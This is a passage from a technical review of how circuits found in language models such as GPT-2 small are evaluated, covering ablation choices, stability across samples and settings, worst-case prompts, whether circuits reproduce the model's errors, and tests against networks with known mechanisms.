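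Optimal ablation therefore sets the component to a constant, a*, which is the same for every prompt:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(M(x, a), M(x)) over the task's prompts

M(x) is the model's normal output on prompt x, M(x, a) is its output with the component fixed at a, and L measures the distance between the two outputs, for example by KL divergence. Li and Janson prove that no replacement chosen independently of the prompt has a lower average loss than the best constant. For example, suppose a random replacement takes one of three values with equal probability, and these values produce average losses of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9. The expected loss is 0.5. Always using the value with a loss of 0.2 would do better, and the best constant does at least as well as that. Zero and the mean are also constants, so they can't have a lower average loss than the best one.

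The theorem doesn't apply to matched counterfactual prompts. A counterfactual that changes only one name shares most of its words with the original prompt, so its activations can pass on useful information about the original.

Li and Janson ablated GPT-2 small's heads and MLPs one at a time on IOI. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11% of the loss under zero ablation, 33% of the loss under mean ablation, and 18% of the loss when activations were replaced with those from random prompts. They attribute the rest of the loss under those three methods to spoofing. If they are right, a typical ablation score mostly measures the disruption caused by the replacement.

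Li and Janson found the same pattern in whole circuits. They searched for the best IOI circuits under each ablation method and compared them at 1,000 connections. With optimal ablation, the KL divergence from the full model was 32% lower than with matched counterfactuals, 62% lower than with averages, and 88% lower than with random prompts.

Li and Janson also found that handmade circuits compare better with circuits found by search when both are measured under optimal ablation. Under the other methods, they found circuits smaller than the handmade IOI circuit with a KL divergence 84–85% lower. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had a KL divergence only 29% lower. They count this in favour of their method, since researchers had built the handmade circuit from a detailed study of the model. But this argument depends on the handmade circuit being nearly right, and Wang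 and colleagues found large gaps in it with their own completeness search.

With optimal ablation, the researcher still has to choose the prompts and the loss. A constant can't carry information about a particular prompt, but it can supply whatever all the prompts have in common, such as the fact that a name comes next. The best constants also depend on which other components are ablated, so each circuit needs its own set. ACDC can't use the method because it would have to fit new constants for every candidate circuit. Li and Janson instead fit the constants and the circuit together by gradient descent, so a low loss partly reflects how well the optimiser fitted the constants.

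Mueller and colleagues later made these choices differently for their benchmark. They start from the mean activation and fit one vector per component before the search begins, with all other components intact. They minimise the loss for predicting the correct next token instead of the distance from the model's own output. Results reported under "optimal ablation" in two papers can therefore come from different tests.

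### Resampled prompts, changed settings and noise

When a program searches for the circuit, changing the measurement can change which circuit it finds as well as the circuit's score. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as a statistical estimate, which should come with a measure of how much it would vary if someone repeated the study.

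They used a family of fast search methods based on edge attribution patching, which uses the model's gradients to estimate the effect of ablating each connection. They ran the searches in GPT-2 small and two one-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2, on IOI, subject–verb agreement and the greater-than task. They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number in at least one of them. If each circuit has 20 connections and they share 10, the index is 10 ÷ 30, or 0.33.

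Some of the instability is present in single connections. Méloux and colleagues measured the exact effect of ablating each connection in GPT-2 small, one prompt at a time, and found that the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. With the gradient estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. A search averages these noisy values and then applies a cut-off, so a small change in the average can add or remove a connection.

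To measure the effect on whole circuits, they drew 100 new sets of prompts from the original set at random with replacement, a procedure called bootstrapping, and repeated the search on each. Some prompts appear several times in such a set, and on average about 37% don't appear at all. They also ran searches on newly generated prompts of the same kind and on paraphrases. The average Jaccard index between circuits for IOI was:

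| Model | Bootstrapped prompts | Newly generated prompts | Paraphrased prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |

Bootstrapping changed the circuits most, probably because each bootstrapped set contains fewer distinct prompts. The better results in the other two columns suggest that larger samples would reduce the instability.

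Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest a Jaccard index of 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrapped sets as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Of the eight combinations of model and task that they bootstrapped, only subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small met this threshold, with an index of 1.00. The circuit found for that combination had only one connection, so a high index isn't much use without the circuit's size.

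Next they kept the data fixed and changed the search's settings, such as the gradient estimate, the replacement value, and whether to combine effects by sum or median. They compared each circuit with the most typical one of the seven they found. These are some of their results for the greater-than task in Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, where circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the model's:

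| Search settings | Connections | Circuit error | Jaccard index with the typical circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients over inputs, sum, mean ablation | 28 | 0.19 | 1.00 |
| Simple gradient, sum, counterfactual activations | 23 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| Integrated gradients over activations, sum, counterfactual activations | 17 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Integrated gradients over inputs, median, counterfactual activations | 10 | 0.20 | 0.09 |

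The last circuit is about as accurate as the typical one but shares only three connections with it. The overlap is low partly because the circuits differ in size. Even if a 10-connection circuit were entirely inside a 28-connection one, the index would be only 0.36.

All five circuits that Méloux and colleagues tested with counterfactual activations had a circuit error of 0.20 and the same KL divergence to two significant figures, despite having between 10 and 23 connections. The model may have several equally good circuits for the task, or the scores may be equal because such small circuits contribute very little and the output mostly reflects the ablated model. Comparing the circuits with an empty one would distinguish the two explanations. The IOI circuits in the same model are even weaker evidence of competing mechanisms, because their predictions differed from the model's on at least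 69% of prompts and none of them explains its behaviour well.

Méloux and colleagues distinguish instability from non-identifiability, which means that even unlimited data could not single out one correct circuit. Unstable results would be expected if the circuit were non-identifiable, but small samples and poor gradient estimates also produce them.

Another experiment used counterfactual inputs made by adding random noise to the representations of the input tokens in GPT-2 small. The circuits changed with the strength of the noise, and the overlap between them varied most, relative to its average, at a strength of about 0.2. Weak and strong noise apparently involve different components, so a circuit found at one strength may not explain the model's response at another.

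When Méloux and colleagues varied many settings at once on the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, 330 circuits still contained, between them, only 464 of the model's 32,491 connections. The most common connection, from the MLP in the second-to-last layer to the output, was in 91.5% of the circuits, but about half of the 464 were in fewer than 10%. Reporting how often each connection appears would let readers see which ones are stable across settings.

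### The multiplicity study

Researchers normally vary only a few settings before publishing a circuit. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) varied seven at once to test whether two competent analysts would reach compatible conclusions about the same model. The question also matters legally because the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document the systems' general logic, and a circuit is one way to do that.

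Mahale used GPT-2 small and the IOI task, and varied seven settings: the search objective, the ablation, the source of the counterfactual activations, the metric, the size threshold, the form of the prompts, and the random seed that selects the prompts. Every option came from published code. Mahale pre-registered the study, committing to the analysis and the criteria for success before running it. A software crash ruled out one of the seven planned search objectives, leaving 15,840 combinations of settings, or specifications.

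No circuit met the pre-registered threshold for 8,279 of these specifications, or 52.3%. The failure rate varied widely by metric. It was 78% for sufficiency, which tests the circuit on its own, 68% for logit difference, and 63% for KL divergence, but only 0.3% for comprehensiveness, which measures the damage from ablating the circuit. As a result, comprehensiveness accounts for 52% of the 7,561 remaining specifications, up from 25% in the original design.

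A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file. The statement records whether the circuit lies mainly in the early, middle or late layers and whether it is sparse, moderate or distributed, so there are nine possible statements. Mahale's flip rate is the probability that two different specifications, drawn at random from the 7,561 that produced a circuit, lead to different statements:

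F = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) ÷ (N(N − 1))

N is the number of specifications, n is the number that lead to a given statement, and the sum runs over all statements. If three of five specifications lead to "early" and two to "late", F is 1 − (3 × 2 + 2 × 1) ÷ (5 × 4), or 0.6. The calculation excludes the 52.3% without a circuit.

The flip rate was 0.73, compared with a maximum of about 0.89 for nine equally common statements. The most common statement, produced by 41% of the specifications, was that the model performs the task with a distributed circuit in the early layers. The second most common, produced by 28%, was that it uses a sparse circuit in the late layers. Even the most lenient version of Mahale's proposed rule required at least 80% of specifications to agree on a statement before it could be filed.

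No single setting was responsible. Holding the metric fixed had the largest effect of any setting, lowering the flip rate to 0.59, while holding the ablation fixed lowered it only to 0.70. Circuit size mattered more. Among circuits with the same number of connections, the flip rate was 0.27, compared with 0.42 for random circuits of matching sizes. The searches therefore found real information about where the model performs the task, although 0.27 is still above the pre-registered limit of 0.20.

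The headline figure of 0.73 reflects differences in size more than contradictory mechanisms. The pool includes 2,492 circuits with 10 connections and 2,692 with 5,000 or more. Nearly a quarter of the pairs match one of these small circuits with one of the large ones, and the statement itself includes the size. The smallest circuits also answered only about half of the prompts correctly. Few researchers would publish such a circuit as an explanation of IOI, even if each setting behind it is defensible. Many of these small circuits probably entered the pool by satisfying comprehensiveness, which a fragment of a working circuit can do.

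Mahale tested whether the circuits could still be different descriptions of the same mechanism by checking whether pairs of circuits got the same prompts right. The pairs agreed on 60% of prompts, but Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.015. Kappa stayed below 0.05 at every circuit size, even where accuracy reached 95%. This is good evidence that the circuits don't behave interchangeably.

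The study covers one model and one task. Its software also lacked optimal ablation, so Mahale tested only some of the defensible specifications.

### Whether disagreement is an error

Researchers could respond to these results by trying to identify the correct metric. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that there often isn't one. Their subject is explanations that highlight or score the parts of an input, and they show that each of eight existing criteria combines three decisions:

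- The comparisons are the altered inputs on which to run the model.
- The assessment is the rule for judging the model's response to each altered input.
- The aggregation is the way to combine those judgements into one score, such as an average or a correlation.

ERASER's sufficiency score tests whether the model's confidence stays high given only the highlighted words, and its comprehensiveness score tests whether confidence falls when those words are removed. If a review contains two equally damning words and the highlight marks only one, the highlight can score well on sufficiency and badly on comprehensiveness. Both scores are correct, because the marked word is enough for the prediction but the model can make the same prediction without it.

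Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement. An explanation has to make an accurate claim about the model, but highlighted words alone don't specify the claim. They recommend that, when criteria disagree, researchers ask which combination of comparisons, assessment and aggregation suits the explanation's use, and report that combination with their reasons. Those reasons can come from the explanation's form, governing rules or purpose.

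Their main example is the notice that American lenders must send to rejected applicants, stating the principal reasons for the decision. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons by Shapley values, which divide a joint effect among the factors that produce it. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit applications add 2.5. The Shapley method assigns 2 to each of the interacting factors, so a notice with room for two reasons lists the missed payments and the recent applications. Yet correcting either interacting factor would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed factor.

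If the notice is meant to help people find errors in their records, this is a poor result. But ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone can also fail. When either of two faults is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting only one changes nothing, so neither would appear on the notice. Ablating heads one at a time has the same weakness when the heads form an OR gate. Shanklin and colleagues don't offer a universal rule for interactions, but they do think the notice's purpose means the applicant should be compared with someone who only just qualified.

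They exclude tests that alter the model itself, so their argument doesn't directly cover circuits, but the three decisions have close counterparts there. The prompts and the ablation determine the comparisons, the logit difference or KL divergence is the assessment, and the order of averaging and dividing is part of the aggregation.

Miller and colleagues similarly conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines a circuit's task. To pass under zero ablation, an IOI circuit must include the components that make the model predict a name, while under mean ablation over IOI-style prompts it only has to select between the names. They found the same dependence on ablation in small networks whose workings are fully known.

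They tested a circuit in Pythia 2.8B that recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When they replaced all the model's activations with averages, the model chose the right sport about a third of the time, as it would by guessing. When they used activations from a prompt about an athlete in another sport, accuracy fell to zero, because the replacements pointed to a wrong answer. The circuit also scored zero under that ablation. Replacing activations with averages tests whether the circuit can supply the answer when the other components are uninformative, while using another athlete's activations also requires it to overcome a misleading signal. The researchers who found the circuit had only wanted to locate where the model recalls the fact, so failing the harder test doesn't refute them.

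Li and Janson are less permissive. They call it spoofing when a replacement sends a misleading signal, and they treat the resulting harm as a fault in the test. This is reasonable for measuring how much information a component carries. But a researcher who wants to know whether a circuit controls the output despite competing signals has a good reason to keep the misleading replacement.

The defence that different ablations measure different things works only if the researcher chooses what to measure before seeing the scores. Otherwise, someone who gets 60% with one ablation and 95% with another can always say that they meant to measure the second. The defence also doesn't apply to every disagreement. Miller and colleagues think that a circuit specified by its connections should be tested by ablating connections, and by that standard the original IOI test ablated the wrong kind of component.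 The defence doesn't cover sampling differences either, because no one intends to measure an average over seven particular prompts or one particular random sample. If the score or the circuit changes when a researcher draws another sample of the same kind, the difference is ordinary estimation error, and the appropriate remedy is a larger sample or a reported range.

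## Results on individual prompts and on the model's errors

A circuit can score 100% on average without matching the model on any prompt, as the two-prompt example showed. It can also score well on average but fail to reproduce the model's mistakes.

### The spread behind the average

Miller and colleagues scored the IOI circuit on individual prompts, ablating heads with averages as in the original test. Some outliers reached tens of thousands of percent, and even the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points. They concluded that the circuit is faithful on average but not on many single prompts. In their view, a good circuit's scores should also have low variance. If the variance is high, the researchers who found the circuit may have partly balanced scores far above 100% against scores below 0%. The scores of the circuit for Python documentation had a similar spread. Miller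 and colleagues urge researchers to evaluate the worst case as well as the average.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, argue that the extreme scores are largely harmless. They measure a circuit's unfaithfulness on a prompt as the distance between its normalised score and 1. For example, changing the counterfactual prompt to the original might raise the model's preference for a singular verb by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.21. The normalised score is then 21 and the unfaithfulness is 20, although the two increases differ by only 0.20. If the model's preference rises by 0.80 on another prompt and the circuit's by 0.40, the unfaithfulness is 0.5, although the difference is twice as large.

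They found this pattern in GPT-2 small on subject–verb agreement. Prompts with a small effect in the model tended to have the worst normalised scores, while the unnormalised gap tended to grow with the effect. Scores still varied across prompts when they searched for a separate circuit for each one, so the variation isn't only due to a shared circuit suiting some prompts better than others. Prompts with a small effect tend to score worse partly because their important contributions are spread over more connections, so a circuit of a given size captures a smaller share of them.

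This explains the outliers better than it explains the wide middle of the distribution that Miller and colleagues found. Even a small gap may change the answer when the model is nearly undecided.

A good average can hide a mixture of mechanisms as well. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, searched for a single circuit in Llama 3.1 8B on an equal mixture of two tasks, addition and recalling which object is in which box. The circuit found on addition alone scored −0.17 on the box task, and the circuit found on the box task alone scored 0.12 on addition, so the model seems to handle the two differently. But the circuit found on the mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task, at least as high as each task's own circuit, so its scores don't show that it combines two mechanisms.

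The same can happen within one task. Rai and colleagues wrote variants of four tasks, such as IOI with three people instead of two, and tested each variant's circuit on the others. Circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of the 136 pairs of variants, in only one direction for 86, and in neither for 7. They counted a transfer as a failure whenever the drop in score exceeded sampling noise, so some failures may be small, but others were large. In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, a circuit for recalling the first object in a list scored 0.93 on that variant and 0.27 on the variant that asks for the eighth.

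### Searching for the worst prompts

In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the prompts on which three published circuits do worst. For each circuit, they paired every one of 1,000 original prompts with every one of 1,000 counterfactual prompts, for a million pairs. For each pair, they replaced the connections outside the circuit with their values on the counterfactual prompt and measured the KL divergence of the output from the full model's output.

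The original tests had matched each prompt more closely to its counterfactual. In IOI, for example, the counterfactual changed the names but kept the place and the object. The main experiment allowed any counterfactual to be paired with any original prompt, on the grounds that the published explanation of IOI doesn't depend on the place or the object. A repeat of the test used a million matched pairs.

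| Circuit | Counterfactual | Mean KL divergence | 99th percentile | Worst found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Any | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| IOI | Matched | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Python documentation | Any | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Python documentation | Matched | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | Any | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Greater-than | Matched | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

If the model is certain of an answer, a divergence of 5.15 means that the circuit gives that answer a probability of about 0.6%. So with unrestricted counterfactuals, the IOI circuit does badly on a typical pair, not just in rare cases. The matched rows are a fairer test of what Wang and colleagues measured. In those rows the average divergence is moderate, but the worst case is still 15 standard deviations above it.

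The prompts on which the circuit matches the model worst look ordinary. In one, Stephen and Jacob have fun at a house, and Jacob gives a necklace. The model continues with "Stephen", while the circuit confidently continues with "Jacob". Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso note that the circuit often fails when the gift is romantic, and suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit become active only in such contexts. Eight of the ten worst prompts they list involve a kiss, a necklace or a ring, which are three of the eight objects in the dataset. But all ten come from sentence templates in which the pair "had a lot of fun" somewhere, so the templates' wording may matter as much as the romantic objects.

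The greater-than circuit performed much better. Even on its ten worst unrestricted pairs, its most likely answer was the same as the model's. These pairs were predictably difficult because the original prompt had a late year such as 1694, which allows few valid endings, and the counterfactual had a year ending in 01, which allows nearly all endings.

A random sample can give an upper bound on a chosen percentile, though not on the worst case overall. To bound the 99th percentile, a researcher can use the value at the 99.5th percentile of the sample. This value is too low only if at least 99.5% of the sample falls in the lower 99% of the distribution, which has a probability of about 5% with 1,049 independent pairs. The bound does not cover the worst 1% of cases, and GPT-2 small predicts the wrong name on less than 1% of IOI prompts. A circuit could therefore have a good 99th percentile and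 still reproduce none of the model's errors.

### Agreement on the model's errors

In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether circuits reproduce those errors. For each prompt, they fixed a list of candidate answers and took the one with the highest logit as the model's or circuit's choice. They calculated how often the two choices matched, separately for prompts the model gets right and prompts it gets wrong. When the model is wrong, the circuit matches only if it gives the same wrong answer.

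| Task | Model | Candidates | Test prompts | Model errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 2 names | 100,000 | 884 |
| Python documentation | Small four-layer model | 14 argument names | 10,000 | 3,536 |
| Easier science questions | Llama 3.1 8B | Answer letters | 1,188 | 91 |
| Easier science questions | Gemma 2 2B | Answer letters | 1,188 | 261 |
| Harder science questions | Llama 3.1 8B | Answer letters | 586 | 122 |
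| Harder science questions | Gemma 2 2B | Answer letters | 586 | 237 |
| Harder science questions | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Answer letters | 586 | 271 |
| Subtraction | Llama 3.1 8B | 0 to 99 | 1,000 | 56 |

The last six rows use prompts from the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues. For IOI, Zhang and colleagues ran the circuits on all 884 prompts the model got wrong and on 10,000 it got right, then weighted the results to represent the full set of 100,000 prompts.

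They tested the handmade IOI circuit and circuits from three automatic methods: ACDC, a gradient-based search called EAP-IG, and Edge Pruning, which learns which connections to keep. All three methods try to match the model's whole output distribution, so they have no built-in preference for correct answers. Under mean ablation, the results were:

| IOI circuit | Size | Agreement when the model is right | Error agreement |
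|---|---|---|---|
| Handmade | 26 heads | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 402 connections | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 connections | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 256–268 connections | 98.3% | 11.4% |

EAP-IG did best on errors, but its circuit contains about a fifth of the model's connections and still misses more than half of them.

An overall agreement score would hide this because errors are so rare. The handmade circuit matches the model on 99.5% of the 99,116 prompts the model answers correctly (about 98,620) and on 15.2% of its 884 errors (about 134), which gives 98.8% agreement across all 100,000 prompts. A rule that always gave the correct name would score 99.1% without reproducing any of the model's errors. The circuit also makes about 500 mistakes on prompts that the model gets right, so only about a fifth of the circuit's mistakes are ones the model also makes.

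Normalised faithfulness doesn't reveal the problem either. For the handmade circuit, it was highest under mean ablation and lowest with activations from a prompt about three other people, but error agreement went the other way:

| Ablation | Normalised faithfulness | Agreement when the model is right | Error agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| Three-name prompt | 0.644 | 91.2% | 40.6% |
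| Optimal | 0.906 | 100.0% | 10.0% |

IOI has only two candidates, so a circuit that chose at random would reproduce half of the model's errors. Error agreement can therefore rise because a circuit has become less reliable. The lower agreement on correctly answered prompts suggests that this happened with the three-name prompt, so the 40.6% doesn't mean that the circuit is a better explanation there.

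### Narrow margins and rare errors

When a model makes a mistake, its wrong answer may score only slightly above the runner-up, so a small difference between the circuit and the model can change which answer comes out on top. To test whether this explains the gap, Zhang and colleagues paired errors with correctly answered prompts on which the margin between the model's top two candidates was the same to within 0.1 logits. They found matches for 805 of the 884 IOI errors.

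Under mean ablation, the handmade circuit agreed with the model on 94.9% of the matched correct prompts and 14.8% of the errors, so narrow margins explain little of the gap. With activations from a three-name prompt, the figures were 71.3% and 40.0%, so the circuit chose the wrong name on 28.7% of the close prompts that the model gets right and 40.0% of those it gets wrong. The circuit therefore carries only a little information about when the model will fail. All 12 combinations of IOI circuit and ablation still had a gap after matching, from 22 to 88 percentage points.

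Margins mattered more on the science questions. For Llama 3.1 on the harder set, with 2% of the connections kept, agreement on correct answers fell from 80.0% to 46.7% after matching, below the 54.9% agreement on errors. For Gemma 2 on the easier set, gaps of 15 to 21 points remained at several circuit sizes. The subtraction results provide little evidence, because only 20 of the 56 errors had a match.

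A small gap between a circuit's agreement with the model's correct answers and its agreement with the model's errors is a good sign only if both percentages are high. Some circuits had almost no gap even under mean ablation. On Python documentation, the EAP-IG circuit with 500 connections matched 65.6% of the model's correct answers and 69.4% of its errors, so it disagreed with the model on about a third of the prompts in each group. For the handmade circuit, switching from mean to counterfactual activations shrank the gap from 41 points to 8, mainly because agreement on correct answers fell from 77.1% to 47.2%.

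Another possible explanation is that the prompts used in a search include too few errors to identify the components behind them. Errors made up only about 1% of the IOI search prompts. However, a gap remained for Gemma 2 on the harder science questions, where errors made up 38.4% of the prompts. With 1% of the connections, the circuit reproduced 80.3% of the correct answers and 54.4% of the errors.

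Zhang and colleagues also ran ACDC on IOI with the errors reweighted to count for half of the total KL divergence. The circuit's agreement with the model rose from 9.3% to 37.0% on errors and fell from 98.7% to 91.0% on correct answers. At the natural error rate, the reweighted circuit would match the model on about 245 more errors and about 7,600 fewer correct answers per 100,000 prompts. A search on 500 errors and 500 correctly answered prompts gave similar agreement, 44.2% on errors and 91.4% on correct answers.

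### Restoring the missing errors

Changing the search prompts did not solve the problem, so Zhang and colleagues looked for the parts of GPT-2 small that the handmade circuit lacks. They considered 3,574 possible additions, each an attention head at a particular token position. Their program repeatedly used gradients to shortlist candidates, tested these exactly, and kept those that helped the circuit reproduce more of the model's errors without losing many correct answers. It added 63 head-position pairs to the original 26, more than tripling the circuit's size.

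They then froze the extension and tested it on 26,000 new prompts, 225 of which the model gets wrong. Agreement with the model on its errors rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on its correct answers fell by 0.41 percentage points, from 99.34% to 98.93%. The extension therefore matched 137 more of the model's errors and 106 fewer of its correct answers. On a further 5,200 prompts, agreement on correct answers fell by 0.85 points, more than the 0.5 points allowed in the search.

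Two controls strengthen the result. Random extensions with a matching structure reached between 17.3% and 41.3% error agreement, with a median of 29.3%, so making the circuit larger helps, but not nearly enough to reach 75.1%. The other control added a constant to the logit of the giver's name, which makes the original circuit more likely to choose the wrong name on every prompt. When Zhang and colleagues set the constant so that the loss on correct answers was the same, error agreement reached only 20.4%. The extension must therefore distinguish the prompts on which GPT-2 fails from the others. The extension also helped when they used activations from three-name prompts, raising error agreement from 40.9% to 60.9% and increasing agreement on correct answers.

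The researchers copied activations between the two circuits to trace how the additions produce the 137 recovered errors. With the additions, the heads that steer attention away from the repeated name receive information about the object, and their signal changes. Copying only this changed signal into the original circuit produced the wrong name on 120 of the 137 prompts. In one example, Courtney gives Sara a bone, and the model wrongly continues with "Courtney" instead of "Sara". Replacing the information about the object with that from a prompt about a snack restored the correct name on 107 of the 137 prompts.

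Errors made by a small margin are easy to reverse, so any change of object might have produced some of those corrections. But 68 of the 107 disappeared when Zhang and colleagues held the steering heads' output fixed, so those 68 depended on that pathway. The finding also fits the worst-case results of uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, in which the circuit's failures varied with the object, even though the object has no role in the published account of IOI.

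A smaller group of errors depends on how the model's first layer processes the recipient's name. Five heads in that layer alter the representation that later heads use to find the name. Copying in the altered representation reproduced the wrong answer on 35 of the 137 prompts.

Zhang and colleagues consider error reproduction a necessary but not sufficient test of a circuit meant to explain a model's behaviour. One of their experiments, with Qwen2.5 on the harder science questions, shows why it isn't sufficient. They added a fitted constant to the logit of each answer letter. On 169 held-out questions, this raised error agreement from 38.5% to 62.8% and agreement on correct answers from 59.3% to 70.3%, without identifying any component that the circuit was missing.

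Whether the test is necessary depends on the claim. A researcher who only wants to know how GPT-2 finds the right name can reasonably leave out an influence that occasionally makes it pick the wrong one. A researcher who uses the circuit to explain why the model failed on a particular prompt can't leave that influence out, because the handmade circuit gives the right answer on most of the prompts where the model fails.

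## Tests against known mechanisms and random controls

Zhang and colleagues had to use the IOI circuit's behaviour to infer what the circuit lacked, because nobody fully knows how GPT-2 performs the task. Researchers can test a metric itself by applying it to a network whose mechanism they built and checking that it favours the true circuit. They can also compare a circuit's score with the scores of random circuits, which have no mechanism to find.

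### Programs compiled into transformers

Tracr is a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a small transformer. The network runs the program exactly, and every part has a known purpose because its weights aren't trained. Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC and two other search methods on two of these networks, one that reverses a sequence and another, X-Proportion, that computes at each position the share of preceding characters that are "x". The methods did not fully recover the circuits that Conmy and colleagues took to be correct.

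Miller and colleagues traced the shortfall to the reference circuits. The X-Proportion network has two layers, each with one attention head and one MLP, but the program uses only the first layer's MLP and the second layer's head. The disputed connection runs from the input to that head, which uses it only to get each token's position. Whether the circuit needs the connection depends on what a researcher replaces its value with. The value from another prompt contains the same positions, so the circuit works without the original connection, but setting the value to zero removes the positions the head needs.

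The reference circuits contained the connections needed under zero ablation, but all three methods substituted activations from other prompts or estimated the effect of doing so. Their scores therefore fell when they omitted a connection that made no difference in their own tests. When Miller and colleagues matched the reference to the methods' ablation, all three recovered both circuits perfectly. Miller and colleagues had also changed two of the methods to score connections instead of whole components. The original versions kept every connection between two important components, including unimportant ones. Even so, perfect recovery is a modest achievement in networks this small, and a compiled program would not be expected to contain the backup heads and negative heads that training produced in GPT-2.

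### Choosing between two circuits

InterpBench, a 2024 benchmark, consists of small transformers trained to contain a given circuit, so their mechanisms are known but their weights are learned. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses ten of these networks and four published circuits from pretrained models to test whether a faithfulness score identifies the better of two circuits of the same size. The published circuits cover the IOI, greater-than and acronym tasks in GPT-2 small, and the Python documentation task in the small four-layer model.

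InterpBench specifies its known circuits as components, but the tests ablate connections, so the circuits first had to be converted. Copying only the listed connections would have cut off some of what those components send to the rest of the network, so the conversion kept all of their outgoing connections. In one network, this enlarged the circuit from 30 connections to 587.

They then compared pairs of circuits in three steps:

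1. Score both circuits on 100 validation prompts, using KL divergence, logit difference or probability difference.
2. On 100 other prompts, replace everything outside each circuit with activations from randomly assigned prompts, and count how often the circuit gives the model's answer. (For the greater-than task, count valid years instead.)
3. If the score prefers the circuit with the lower count, record the pair as misranked.

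Suppose circuit B matches 96% of the model's answers and circuit W matches 90%, but W has the lower KL divergence. KL divergence then misranks the pair, and choosing W on that basis lowers agreement by 6 percentage points. Ranking at random would misrank about half of the pairs that aren't tied.

In one experiment, Geng and colleagues made the circuits by editing the reference, replacing anything from a single part to 75% of its parts with others from outside it. With activations from other prompts, KL divergence misranked 3.7% of the pairs of edited circuits, logit difference 6.1% and probability difference 5.2%. In another, they took the circuits from four search methods, running each method 30 times per task. These circuits tend to be closer in quality, and the scores misranked more of them:

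| Models | Replacement value | KL divergence | Logit difference | Probability difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | Other prompts | 18.0% | 16.4% | 17.6% |
| Pretrained | Mean | 27.6% | 27.0% | 30.4% |
| Pretrained | Zero | 41.2% | 38.2% | 39.9% |
| Constructed | Other prompts | 8.7% | 21.7% | 7.4% |
| Constructed | Mean | 12.0% | 23.0% | 10.5% |
| Constructed | Zero | 28.9% | 27.0% | 26.9% |

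The rates are mostly higher in the pretrained models, but the two groups also differ in their tasks, their circuits and how often pairs tie. Logit difference may do poorly in the constructed models because Geng and colleagues scored a larger logit difference as better even when it exceeded the model's. Probability difference has the same flaw, but it can't go above 1.

Most of the misrankings with activations from other prompts were minor. For KL divergence in the pretrained models, the median loss was 0.67 percentage points, and only 36 of 959 misranked pairs lost five points or more. Geng and colleagues ran each of the 100 test prompts with three replacement prompts, so on most tasks 0.67 points is two answers out of 300. A new sample of test prompts could easily reverse the order of many of these pairs.

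Sampling error can't explain the worst results under zero ablation. In one InterpBench network, the known circuit matched 99.9% of the model's answers. Circuits with three quarters of its connections replaced matched about 11% on average, yet under zero ablation all 30 of them had a better KL score than the known circuit. Mean ablation misranked none of the 180 edited circuits for that network against the known one. The known circuit probably relies on signals from outside it that are the same on every prompt, like the token positions in the Tracr network, and that zero ablation removes. Across the ten constructed networks, a quarter of zero ablation's misrankings that involved the known circuit had a KL gap above 48. A gap that large means zero ablation made the better circuit give the model's answer almost no probability.

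Geng and colleagues call this effect context distortion, because the score partly reflects how well a circuit performs with its altered inputs. To test this explanation, they selected 100 misranked pairs from the search results and restored some of the intact model's signals outside the circuits, trying up to 50 random selections per pair. For 96 pairs, at least one selection corrected the ranking on both the validation and the test prompts. For 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was enough. Chance could account for some of the corrections with so many attempts, so the natural comparison is how often the same search can overturn a correct ranking.

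Another problem is that the study decides which circuit is better by measuring agreement with the model while the rest of the network runs on other prompts' activations, which is itself a faithfulness score. This score favours metrics that use the same ablation, which may partly explain why mean and zero ablation look worse in the table. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can match the model's answers without containing its mechanism. The comparisons with InterpBench's known circuits are less open to this objection, because there the circuit with the higher agreement is usually also the one the designers built in.

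Reporting several metrics doesn't remove the problem. In 8.5% of the comparisons between search results in pretrained models, all three metrics gave the worse circuit a better score.

### Overlap with a published circuit

Most behaviours of real models have no built-in circuit to check against, so researchers often grade a search method by how much of a published circuit it recovers, which assumes the published circuit is right. In Geng and colleagues' tests, the published circuit for Python documentation matched only 34% of its model's answers, and three of the four search methods produced circuits that did better on average. Miller and colleagues note that overlap can also mislead if the published circuit came from a different kind of ablation, as the Tracr results show.

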